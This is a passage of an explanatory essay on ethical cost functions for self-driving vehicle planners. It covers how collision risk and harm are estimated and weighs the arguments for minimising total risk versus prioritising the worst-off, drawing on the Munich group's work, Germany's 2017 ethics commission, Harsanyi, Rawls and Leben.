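# Ethical cost functions for ranking trajectories: total risk, the worst-off and equal treatment

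## How a planner scores trajectories and estimates the risk to each person

A self-driving vehicle chooses its movements with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible movement a number so that the software can pick the lowest. The number usually reflects engineering aims such as arriving on time and braking gently. An ethical cost function adds terms for the danger that each movement brings to the people nearby, including the vehicle's own passengers. A widely discussed version comes from a group around the engineer Maximilian Geisslinger at the Technical University of Munich, who turned three moral principles into such terms: minimise the total risk, give priority to the worst-off, and treat people equally. These principles can produce different rankings of the same movements, though few people would object to any of them in the abstract. All three are applied to estimates of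 the risk to each person on the road, so it helps to know first where those estimates come from.

### Many trajectories, one choice

The software of most self-driving vehicles works in stages. Perception software turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, prediction software forecasts where everyone else will go, the planner decides where the vehicle should go, and a controller converts that decision into steering and braking. The planner's output is a trajectory, which is a planned path and the speed at each moment over the next few seconds. Passing a cyclist at 30 km/h and at 50 km/h along the same path are therefore different trajectories, with different dangers.

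The ego vehicle is the vehicle that does the planning. A road user is any vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that the planner counts as one entry, so a bus carrying forty people and a lone pedestrian each count as one road user.

The planner in Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), uses sampling, which means that it generates a large set of trajectories before judging them. It starts from a reference path, roughly the centre line of the lanes that lead to the destination, and describes every position by its distance along that path and its sideways offset from it. The planner then lists several offsets and speeds that the vehicle could reach in two seconds. For each combination, it computes a smooth curve from the present state to the end state, keeping jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as low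 as possible. Five offsets and five speeds make 25 trajectories. Geisslinger tried looking further ahead than two seconds, but this took more computing time and brought no significant improvement.

Before scoring the trajectories, the planner sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, above a ceiling on acceptable risk, and valid. It then applies the cost function only to those in the best level available, so the vehicle always has a trajectory to follow, even when none is valid.

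The usual cost function is a weighted sum:

$$J_{total}(u) = \sum_i w_i\,J_i(u)$$

Here u is a trajectory, each J measures something undesirable about it, and each w is the weight given to that measure. A typical comfort term adds up the squared jerk along the trajectory. A typical progress term adds up the squared gap between the actual and desired speed, and a safety term may penalise closeness to obstacles. Safety and progress usually conflict, since driving slowly is safer but takes longer. When no valid trajectory exists, the Munich planner drops the comfort and progress terms and scores the remaining trajectories on risk alone.

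The vehicle then starts along the trajectory that the cost function ranks best. After a tenth of a second, the planner uses fresh data to make a new plan, which replaces the old one. It therefore uses the cost function to make ten small choices every second, almost all of them routine.

Instead of sampling trajectories and picking one from the list, a planner can use a solver that searches directly for the best trajectory. Geisslinger preferred sampling partly because it allows any form of cost function, and partly because it generates and judges trajectories in separate steps, which makes it easier to see why one trajectory was chosen. Allowing any form is useful for moral terms such as the greatest harm to anyone. The person facing the greatest harm can change as the trajectory changes, and solvers that rely on a smooth cost function handle that switch badly.

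Calculating the ethical cost terms takes very little time compared with producing the estimates they use. Geisslinger's prototype, written in Python and running on one core of a laptop processor, took about 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory for ordinary planning and another 1.3 for estimating risks. The ethical cost terms accounted for about 0.1% of the extra time for ethics. Forecasting the movements of five road users added 85 milliseconds, so even with 25 trajectories the prototype would exceed its limit of a tenth of a second if it ran every step in sequence. Faster code and parallel computing can probably close that gap.

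### The truck and the cyclist

A car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Nobody has made a mistake and a crash is unlikely, but the car's position in its lane still affects how risk is divided between the cyclist and the car's occupants. If the car keeps to the right, it is slightly more likely to collide with the cyclist, who would be hurt far worse than the people in the car. If it keeps to the left, it is slightly more likely to collide with the truck, and the car's occupants would be more at risk of injury because the truck is heavier.

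Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, took this picture from a 2019 article by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. They point out that a 2014 Google patent had already described how a vehicle might position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. Next to a truck and a cyclist, such a vehicle would move towards the cyclist. A safety term that covers only the ego vehicle is enough to produce this behaviour, even if no programmer decided that cyclists matter less.

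The European Union has regulated this kind of shift before. It banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they protect the car and make collisions worse for pedestrians and cyclists. A preference for the right-hand side of the lane is harder to spot than a bull bar, because it is set by a few weights in the software and an inspector would have to know to look for it.

The planner also cannot avoid the question by refusing all risk, because any vehicle that moves through traffic puts some risk on somebody. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) notes that human drivers often tolerate a small amount of risk, while most of the planning methods it reviews rule out any collision. A planner with that rule may find no acceptable trajectory and stop the vehicle where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot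 problem.

### From trolley cases to risk

Public debate about self-driving cars has mostly focused on the more dramatic question of whom a car should hit if its brakes fail. This question adapts the trolley problem, a philosopher's thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

Geisslinger and his co-authors argued in 2021 that the trolley problem fits driving badly. A planner works with probabilities rather than certain deaths, and it chooses from a continuous range of trajectories rather than two options. The problem also usually leaves out how everyone got into that position, which may matter for who ought to bear the danger.

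Legal guidance supported the same approach. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in 2017 that software must not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. It did not object to minimising the probable number of victims before it is settled who they would be. In 2020, a European Commission expert group went further and recommended handling dilemmas through principles of risk distribution. On that view, a trolley case is an extreme version of ordinary driving, with every probability equal to one.

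Somebody still has to decide how much each person's risk should count. But that moral decision now applies to lane positions and following distances, which come up on every journey, and the risk can be calculated.

### The chance of a collision

The calculation needs two quantities for each road user and each trajectory. The collision probability, p, is the estimated chance that the road user is hit if the ego vehicle takes that trajectory. Harm, H, is the estimated injury if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (greatest). Risk, R, is their product:

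$$R = p \times H$$

A 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.5 and a 1% chance of a collision with harm 1 both give a risk of 0.01.

To get p, the planner needs to forecast where everyone else will be. The Munich group trained a neural network for this. Its inputs are up to two seconds of a vehicle's past positions, the positions of its neighbours and an image of the lanes. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the vehicle's position and how far off that prediction may be. Each prediction is a bivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped hill of probability over the road. Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to the place where the vehicle actually went, so a confident but wrong forecast gets a large penalty.

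The planner then lays the outline of the ego vehicle, as the trajectory would place it at that moment, over the hill. The share of the hill that falls within the outline is approximately p:

$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\!\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

where f is the height of the hill and the limits are the edges of the ego vehicle. Since other vehicles also have length, the software uses three hills, for the front, middle and rear.

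A lane position can therefore carry risk even when the most likely forecast has the cyclist riding straight on and the car passing with room to spare. The forecast also gives a small probability to positions further out, for the cases where the cyclist swerves round a pothole. Moving the car half a metre to the right makes it overlap more of those positions, which raises p. This distribution covers only the uncertainty in the forecast. Sensor errors and pedestrians hidden behind parked vans would add to p, but the planner as built leaves them out.

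### The harm if it happens

How badly would the person be hurt? The planner has little to go on. It has no data on how many people are in the other car, where they sit, or whether they are wearing seat belts. It does have estimates of speed, mass and direction, and a known type of road user. From these it works out the change in speed that each party would undergo in the collision, which is a reasonable guide to the violence of the blow. The first step is the speed at which the two parties, A and B, approach each other:

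$$v_{rel} = \sqrt{v_B^2+v_A^2-2\cos\alpha\; v_B\, v_A}$$

with v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. The masses, m, then divide this speed between the two, and the lighter party gets the larger part. Party A's share is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{rel}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

An example with invented figures shows how unevenly a collision can divide the change in velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at right angles at 20 km/h. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Their speed relative to the car is about 54 km/h. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 51 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h. If the same car collides with a 15-tonne truck instead, the car undergoes ten elevenths of the total change in velocity.

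A curve then converts the change in speed into harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, fitted it to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of the US road safety agency:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

This logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, stays low for small changes in speed, climbs steeply, then levels off just below 1. The constants c₀ and c₁ set where it climbs and how steeply, and the last constant adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists, have separate curves. The unprotected curve gives a higher harm value for the same change in speed.

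The curve estimates the chance of an injury graded MAIS3+. Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), from 1 for minor to 6 for the most severe. A person's MAIS, or maximum AIS, is the grade of their worst injury. So H is the estimated chance that the victim of such a collision suffers at least one injury of grade 3 (serious) or higher.

An H of 1 means that a serious injury is certain, which is a little different from "the greatest possible harm". The injury need not be fatal, since a badly broken leg and a fatal head wound both count as serious. The paper assumes that the chance of serious injury rises with overall severity, and it deliberately avoids ruling on whether death is worse than a life-long disability. The choice is defensible, and it makes R easier to interpret. R is the chance of being hit times the chance of serious injury if hit, which equals the chance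 of being hit and seriously injured.

In the database's raw figures, a blow to the driver's side of a car appears more harmful than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied. The model therefore treats the two sides symmetrically.

### What the harm estimate ignores

By design, the model excludes age, sex, quality of life and property damage. Germany's ethics commission ruled out distinctions by personal characteristics such as age and sex. The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles also forbid any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Measures that count years of healthy life would conflict with the same prohibition because they favour the young and fit.

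The harm model includes the type of road user because the EU rules require the vehicle to take vulnerability into account, and because whether someone is inside a car is a fact about the collision more than about the person. This distinction is not perfectly clean, since age also affects how badly a collision injures someone. An eighty-year-old pedestrian is more likely than a twenty-year-old to be seriously injured by the same impact, so a model without age will tend to underestimate the older person's harm. Age is left out anyway because non-discrimination was given priority over accuracy.

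### One number per person

So far there is a p and an H for every tenth of a second of the trajectory, and hence a whole series of risks for each person. The planner keeps only the largest:

$$R(u) = \max_t\; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

If a cyclist's risk over three successive moments is 0.004, 0.018 and 0.011, the trajectory gets the maximum, 0.018, for that cyclist. Adding the values would be wrong, because they mostly describe the same possible collision at different moments. Taking the maximum is still a simplification, because it gives the same score to a trajectory that puts the cyclist at that risk for an instant and one that does so for two seconds.

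Later work has kept much of this recipe. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same type of injury curve, the same product and the same maximum over time, with one risk for the ego vehicle and another for the other party. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk more carefully, as the average severity over all the collisions that could happen at a given moment, each weighted by its probability:

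$$R = \int s(z)\,f(z)\,dz$$

Here z stands for everything that determines the collision (positions, heading, speeds), s is its severity, f is how probable it is, and the integral runs over all the cases in which the two parties touch. To compute the integral, the method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and makes severity depend on which circles meet, so that a front-to-side crash can count for more than a front-to-rear one. If severity were the same in every case, the integral would reduce to p times a constant. The refinement seems to improve accuracy, but it complicates ethical planning because it yields R without a single H. A term based on harm alone, such as the worst-off term, would need to get that H from somewhere else.

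*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners estimate risk from the ego vehicle's side, as if it looked much the same from everyone else's. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver had no idea it was coming. The paper also says that the Munich planner ignores differences between the two parties in both uncertainty and severity. This seems too strong on severity, since the formula for the change in speed is there to give the truck and the car, or the car and the cyclist, different values. The criticism holds on uncertainty, because the planner uses a single collision probability for both parties to a collision, based on what the ego vehicle can forecast.

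It also counts only collisions that involve the ego vehicle, so the table leaves out any risk that the truck and the cyclist hit each other.

### An invented example

The following made-up figures compare three trajectories for the car between the truck and the cyclist. The occupant's figures are for a collision between the car and the truck, and the cyclist's are for a collision with the car, so the two can have different probabilities on the same trajectory. For simplicity, the example ignores the truck driver and the slight jolt that the occupant would feel if the car hit the cyclist.

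| Trajectory | Occupant: p | Occupant: H | Occupant: R | Cyclist: p | Cyclist: H | Cyclist: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

These example risks are far larger than any in normal driving, to keep the arithmetic readable. A risk of 0.018 is nearly a one-in-fifty chance of serious injury within two seconds. In one of Geisslinger's simulation runs, with a planner that had a risk ceiling but no ethical terms, the average risk was about 0.00007.

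The cyclist's risk is 0.018 on both trajectory 1 and trajectory 2, because the collision is 50% more likely on trajectory 2 but the harm is a third lower.

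## The case for minimising total risk

The occupant's and the cyclist's risks add up to 0.020 on trajectory 1, 0.030 on trajectory 2 and 0.032 on trajectory 3. A planner that minimised only total risk would therefore choose trajectory 1.

People who defend this rule believe that everyone's safety matters equally, so a 1% chance of serious injury is as bad for a cyclist as for a passenger, and as bad for a stranger as for the car's owner. They conclude that the best trajectory is the one with the least total expected harm. The source papers call this the Bayes principle, after the rule in decision theory of choosing the option with the best probability-weighted result. Geisslinger and colleagues describe it as a utilitarian demand, because a benefit to one person can outweigh a risk to another.

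The total is also roughly the number of serious injuries to expect, since each risk is a chance of serious injury. If a thousand cars met the truck and the cyclist, trajectory 1 would lead to about 20 serious injuries, trajectory 2 to 30 and trajectory 3 to 32. Anyone who prefers trajectory 3 to trajectory 1 therefore has to justify about 12 more serious injuries.

A selfish planner would also choose trajectory 1, because the occupant's risk is lowest there. The two planners choose differently when protecting the occupant raises the cyclist's risk by more than it lowers the occupant's. If the cyclist's risk on trajectory 1 were 0.031, the total would be 0.033. A planner that minimised total risk would then choose trajectory 2, while the selfish planner would still choose trajectory 1.

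### A sum or an average

In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues wrote the total-risk term, J_B, as a plain sum over the n road users in the scene:

$$J_B(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(u)$$

Their 2023 paper divides the sum by the number of road users:

$$J_B(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(u)$$

If J_B is the whole cost function, the two versions rank trajectories identically. The planner compares trajectories through the same scene, so n is the same for each, and dividing every total by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The averages in the example are 0.010, 0.015 and 0.016.

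The division matters when J_B is combined with other terms in a cost function. Without it, the sum would grow with the number of people nearby, so total risk would count for more against comfort or progress on a busy street than on an empty one. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want the balance between the terms to depend on how many people were present.

But averaging risk gives each person's safety less weight when more people are nearby. Suppose that slowing down would cut one pedestrian's risk by 0.01. This lowers the average by 0.005 in a scene with two road users, but by only 0.0005 in a scene with twenty, so the pedestrian's safety counts a tenth as much against the lost time. The plain sum seems closer to the idea that everyone's risk counts the same.

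Neither version quite counts people equally, because both treat a full bus as one road user. A strict defender of the principle would multiply the bus's risk by the number of passengers, if the software had that number.

### Why add the risks together?

One reason to minimise total risk is that, as Geisslinger points out, it varies with the trajectory. Theories of fair distribution often deal instead with a fixed stock of something, such as money or donor organs. A principle that covered only how to divide the risk would give no reason to choose a trajectory with less of it.

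The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics. The argument needs two main assumptions. The first is expected-utility theory, in which the value of an uncertain option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Harsanyi applied this both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. The second, which philosophers call ex-ante Pareto, is that if one option is at least as good as another for everyone, given the chances each person faces, it is at least as good overall.

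Here is the central step, moved to the road. Under policy X, there is a 50% chance that a cyclist and a passenger both suffer a serious injury, and a 50% chance that neither does. Under policy Y, exactly one of them suffers a serious injury, with a 50% chance for each. Both people face the same 50% chance under either policy, so by ex-ante Pareto the policies are equally bad. Let B stand for how bad an outcome is, and set it to zero when nobody is injured. Then

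$$\tfrac12 B(\text{both}) = \tfrac12 B(\text{cyclist}) + \tfrac12 B(\text{passenger})$$

and so

$$B(\text{both}) = B(\text{cyclist}) + B(\text{passenger})$$

Harms to different people therefore add up. If it also makes no moral difference which of the two is injured, their harms get equal weight, and the result is J_B.

Some people will feel that X and Y are not equally bad. Under Y, one person always suffers while the other is unhurt, which may seem unfair. It is reasonable to resist the argument for this reason, but doing so means giving up one of the assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who reject ex-ante Pareto when outcomes are uncertain.

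Harsanyi's other well-known argument, from 1953, uses an impartial observer. Here, the observer would choose between the trajectories with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the scene, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi held that moral judgements should match this observer's preferences. In the example, the observer would have a 1.0% chance of serious injury on trajectory 1, 1.5% on trajectory 2 and 1.6% on trajectory 3, so an observer who wanted to avoid serious injury would choose trajectory 1. These chances are the same as the averages from the 2023 version of J_B.

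Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, questions two of the argument's assumptions, that all observers would agree on how good or bad it is to be a particular person in a particular situation, and that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. The first is less of a problem for a planner, because it already treats a serious injury as equally bad for everyone, but the second is harder to avoid. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the equal chance expresses a moral ideal of impersonality. The philosopher John Rawls, whose focus on the worst outcome Harsanyi attacked, left probabilities out of his own thought experiment because he wanted to express different ideals, including autonomy and reciprocity. If Moehler is right, the impartial observer argument will mostly persuade people who already think morality should be impersonal in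 this sense.

### What the German commission allowed

Some support for the principle comes from a less utilitarian source, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The transport minister appointed this panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives in 2016, under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. It published twenty rules the following year.

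Rule 9, which covers unavoidable accidents, bans distinctions by personal features and then adds, "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." The next sentence may seem to soften this prohibition: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." Finally, under the rule, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

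The commission reconciled the two quoted sentences by distinguishing cases where the victims are already known from cases where they are not. It relied on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others would turn the victims into mere instruments. When engineers program a car, however, nobody knows who will be injured, so reducing the number of injuries is in everyone's interest, including that of the eventual victims. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

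This permission applied only if the programming reduced the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save.

Geisslinger treats the report as support for J_B. According to the dissertation, letting one person's benefit outweigh another's risk is explicitly in line with the commission, and the planner's risk assessment meets the equal-measure condition. The second claim looks wrong because J_B includes no test of whether each person's risk goes down. For example, choosing trajectory 1 over trajectory 3 cuts the total by more than a third but raises the cyclist's risk from 0.016 to 0.018.

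It is also debatable whether the victims are still unknown when the planner calculates the risks. Engineers write the formula without knowing whom it will affect, but the software applies it to a particular cyclist and passenger. With collision probabilities of 2%, one can still say that there is no victim yet. This becomes harder to say as the probabilities approach one, but the formula stays the same. When Geisslinger and colleagues applied J_B to the trolley problem, it gave a total risk of 1 for killing one person and 5 for killing five, and so favoured killing the one. The commission had refused to allow that trade-off. A planner that followed rule 9 would probably have to stop using J_B above some collision probability, but the commission did not suggest a threshold.

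### A low total can rest on one person

Geisslinger gives a simple case in which minimising total risk seems to choose the wrong option. Option A gives one person a 50% chance of a collision with harm 1.0 and leaves a second person safe. Option B gives each person a 50% chance of a collision with harm 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so minimising J_B selects A. Geisslinger finds this rather unintuitive and sees reasons to prefer B, which spreads the risk more evenly and avoids the most severe harm.

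How much this weakens the principle depends on what the harm numbers mean. If they measure the severity of injuries but greatly understate the worst ones, the fault may lie in the scale. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point against Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities. Utility need not rise in proportion to well-being, and if it rises more slowly at higher levels, losses to people who are already badly off count for more. Squaring the harm values has a comparable effect here. Option A would still score 0.5, option B would drop to 0.36, and a planner that minimised the total would choose B.

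In the Munich planner, though, H is the chance of a serious injury, so option B leads to 60 serious injuries per hundred cases and option A to 50. Some serious injuries are much worse than others, which still gives some reason to square H. But there is much less reason than before, because in expected-utility theory a 60% chance of a bad outcome is 60% as bad as the certainty of it. So a defender of total risk has to accept option A and explain why it is right.

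The usual objection, which Rawls made famous in 1971, is that adding up risks ignores the separateness of persons. A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though it were one person. Harsanyi's observer has a 25% chance of injury under option A and 30% under B, but gains from A only because the observer might turn out to be either person. The actual first person has a 50% chance of serious injury under A, and all of the benefit goes to somebody else.

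This case is a weaker example of the objection than it first appears. Moving from B to A raises the first person's risk by 0.2 and lowers the second person's by 0.3, so the choice favours the person with more at stake. Minimising J_B always has this result when only two people are affected and their interests conflict. The objection is more troubling when many people are affected. Suppose a trajectory adds 0.3 to one cyclist's risk and takes 0.02 off the risk of each of twenty other people. The total falls by 0.1, so J_B ranks the trajectory as better, even though each of the twenty has far less at stake than the cyclist.

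### Does everyone gain over many journeys?

Defenders can reply that looking at one encounter at a time is misleading. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. If everyone spent equal time in each position, each person's long-run risk would be the average risk, and minimising J_B would minimise it for everyone. In the two-person case, someone equally likely to be in either position would have a 25% chance of serious injury under A and 30% under B. A person who faced more risk one day for the benefit of "somebody else" would receive that benefit on another day. Harsanyi's equal chance would then describe how people actually travel, and the commission's comparison with vaccination would fit well.

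Simulations partly support minimising total risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios with a planner that minimised the risk to its own vehicle, one that minimised the risk to other road users, and one that counted both. Compared with the planner that counted only its own vehicle's risk, the one that counted both lowered the risk to others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Overall risk stayed the same or fell. The planner that counted only the risk to others produced the highest overall risk of the three.

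The car's own occupants lost out in these simulations, but they benefit when they walk, because every other car then protects them as other road users. However, the figures for other road users are averages, so some individuals may have been worse off, and the paper gives no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists.

Those are the people for whom the reply is most likely to fail. Let q be the share of encounters like the one in the example that a person goes through as the cyclist, with the rest as the car's occupant. On trajectory 1, their average risk per encounter is

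$$0.018\,q + 0.002\,(1-q)$$

On trajectory 3 it is 0.016 whatever q is. Trajectory 1 is better for anyone who is the cyclist less than seven times out of eight (q below 0.875), but someone who always cycles is better off with trajectory 3. The reply does work against trajectory 2, which is no better than trajectory 1 for someone who always cycles and worse for everybody else.

Real figures would change the threshold, and with some of them nobody would lose. But many people walk or cycle almost everywhere, including children, people who cannot afford a car and people whose disabilities prevent them from driving. Over many journeys, they are repeatedly on the same side of the trade. Errors in the estimates can also accumulate. For example, because the harm model leaves out age, J_B will tend to accept too much risk for an older pedestrian at every encounter.

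Automated cars may turn out to be much safer than human drivers, in which case even the full-time cyclist would gain from their arrival. This is a good argument for automated cars but a poor one for J_B, because the same cars could follow a different rule that left the cyclist safer still.

The defender can also accept that full-time cyclists lose. Compared with trajectory 3, trajectory 1 causes two additional serious injuries to cyclists per thousand encounters and prevents fourteen to occupants, and many people will find that a good enough reason to choose it. But this reasoning assumes that the gains to some people can outweigh the losses to others, which the separateness objection disputes.

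## The case for giving priority to the worst-off

In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues described a variant of the trolley problem in which minimizing total risk does not favor either option. A vehicle must hit either one person, who will suffer a harm of 1, or five people, who will each suffer a harm of 0.2, so the total is 1 either way. Most people would probably choose the five lesser injuries, because none of the five stands to lose nearly as much as the single person. This reasoning compares harms person by person instead of adding them up, so it avoids the separateness objection. It suggests choosing the trajectory on which the worst-off person fares best.

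The rule would also protect a cyclist from a trajectory that raises the cyclist's risk by 0.3 so that twenty other people each face 0.02 less. If the cyclist ends up with the greatest risk, no number of small gains to others can justify that trajectory.

### What Rawls argued

The best-known argument for such a rule comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own age, wealth, talents or religion. Any of them might turn out to have the worst place in society, so Rawls argued that they would choose by maximin, which means taking the option whose worst possible result is best.

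Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, Rawls's choosers have no probabilities with which to calculate an average. Rawls thought that maximin made sense only in unusual conditions, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable. A planner does not meet the first condition. Geisslinger and colleagues introduce maximin as a strategy for cases with no information about probabilities, although their planner estimates a probability for every collision.

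Rawls also meant the argument to govern the choice of principles for a whole society. Feldhaus (2026), in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describes the four stages Rawls had in mind: people choose the principles, write a constitution, pass laws and apply the laws to particular cases. The veil lifts a little at each stage, and by the last one everybody has all the facts. A car deciding where to drive belongs to that last stage. Feldhaus concludes that a follower of Rawls should apply the difference principle there instead of maximin. The difference principle, one of those Rawls thought people would choose behind the veil, allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

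Both rules favour the worst-off, but Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects in life, who are not necessarily the people nearest the car.

### Leben's algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben applied maximin to collisions in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action the car could take. It then finds the lowest of these probabilities for each action and picks the action whose lowest probability is highest.

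Suppose, with invented figures, that braking gives the passenger a 99% chance of survival and the pedestrian 80%, while swerving gives the passenger 82% and the pedestrian 90%. A car that gives priority to the worst-off would swerve, because the lowest chance of survival is 82% if it swerves and 80% if it brakes. A car that maximised the expected number of survivors would brake, because braking gives 1.79 expected survivors and swerving gives 1.72.

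Ties were harder to handle. Leben (2019) says in *Ethics for Robots* that the earlier version crossed out every copy of the tied lowest value and compared what remained. In the ordinary trolley case, this removes all the deaths from both options and leaves only survivors, so the car chooses at random between killing one person and killing five.

Leben gave up this method because it can miss an obvious improvement. Take two options that give three people (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), where higher numbers are better. The first option is better for the second person and worse for nobody. But the old method removes every 1, which leaves 2 as the lowest value in both, so it ranks the options equally. The book therefore removes only one copy of the tied value from each option at a time. That leaves (2, 2) and (1, 2), and the first option wins. This procedure, called leximin, also favours saving the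 five people in the trolley case.

Under leximin, the number of people still matters only when the losses are exactly equal. If the single person would certainly die without rescue, but each of the five would have a 1% chance of surviving without it, leximin would save the single person, because the lowest chance of survival would then be 1% rather than zero. It would accept 4.95 expected deaths to avoid one.

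The algorithm's estimates also differ from the Munich planner's. Leben would let a car use a pedestrian's age and size if it could detect them, because they affect the chance of survival. Under maximin, using this information would usually protect older people, since a frail pedestrian is more likely to be the worst-off person. Using age would still conflict with the Munich group's decision to leave it out.

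### Why accept maximin at all?

Leben considers Harsanyi's challenge using a game for six players. One option gives everybody 10 units of some good, and the other gives one player 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any player can expect 10 units from the first option and 20 from the second, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours the second. Leben accepts that self-interested people should maximise expected value when they know the probabilities, but replies that the veil should also hide how many people occupy each position. The choosers would then know that somebody gets nothing, but not whether this happens to five people or five million, and they would have to choose the safer option.

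The thicker veil hides the numbers to make everyone's interests identical. If people knew that only 2% of the population was disabled, they could gamble on not being disabled. This explains why someone who already favours the worst-off would want the thicker veil, but it gives Harsanyi little reason to accept it. The restriction is also odd for a car that has already counted the people in front of it, and even under leximin the number of people matters when their losses are equal.

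Leben's book also gives an argument that does not depend on the veil. He holds that morality exists to help self-interested people cooperate, and that we should judge moral rules by how well they do this. In one game, two players can each get 2 units by cooperating, or one can exploit the other and get 1,000 while the other gets nothing. Maximin recommends cooperating, while a rule that maximizes the total recommends exploitation.

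Feldhaus objects that morality may have begun as a way to solve cooperation problems but has since become more than that, as our concern for those who cannot cooperate suggests. This seems right as a criticism of the general theory, but the argument still has some force when applied to road traffic, because people who walk or cycle would have little reason to welcome automated cars that regularly shifted risk onto them.

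### Keeling's objections

The philosopher Geoff Keeling published a reply to Leben's 2017 paper in 2018. Feldhaus groups Keeling's criticisms into three objections. One is that the veil of ignorance should not be used for decisions about particular collisions, for the reason given above about Rawls's last stage. Another is that these decisions do not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Leben's later argument from cooperation partly answers both, because it defends maximin without relying on Rawls's authority.

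Keeling's remaining objection is that the algorithm gives the wrong answer in particular cases. Some of these arise because it takes only survival into account. According to Feldhaus, Keeling argues that the algorithm can select outcomes that the passenger could not rationally consent to. For example, suppose that one action has a 0.1% chance of killing the passenger and otherwise leaves everyone unhurt, while another will certainly paralyse the passenger but kill nobody. The algorithm would choose paralysis, although many passengers would prefer the small risk of death.

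In his book, Leben partly deals with this by proposing a single scale of injury with death at the far end, though he is open to placing the most debilitating survivable injury there instead. Geisslinger and colleagues say they avoid the problem by estimating probability and harm separately. That is true of R, which multiplies the two, but much less clear for their worst-off term, which leaves out probability.

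Keeling also argues that maximin gives too much weight to the worst-off person. In one of his cases, the car can prevent its passenger's death only by causing lifelong injuries to several pedestrians. Maximin protects the passenger no matter how many pedestrians would be injured.

Leben replied that such cases are very unlikely, and that he would always rather be a pedestrian with a lifelong injury than the passenger who dies. Feldhaus points out that not everyone shares this preference. Even if everyone did, that would only show that dying is worse for one person than a lifelong injury, whereas Keeling asked whether one death is worse than lifelong injuries to a hundred people. The appeal to rarity is also weak, since Leben himself argues in his book that extreme cases are worth studying because they reveal how an algorithm will make small adjustments on ordinary journeys, and that these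 adjustments add up.

### The greatest harm on a trajectory

The worst-off term in the Munich planner, J_M, borrows the name maximin but measures something else. The 2021 paper defines it as the greatest harm that any road user could suffer on a trajectory:

$$J_M(u)=\max_i H_i(u)$$

The 2023 version by Geisslinger and colleagues adds the harm exponent γ, which is at least 1 and brings the term to the scale of the others:

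$$J_M(u)=\Big[\max_i H_i(u)\Big]^{\gamma}$$

If J_M is the whole cost function, γ makes no difference, because raising every value to the same positive power keeps them in the same order.

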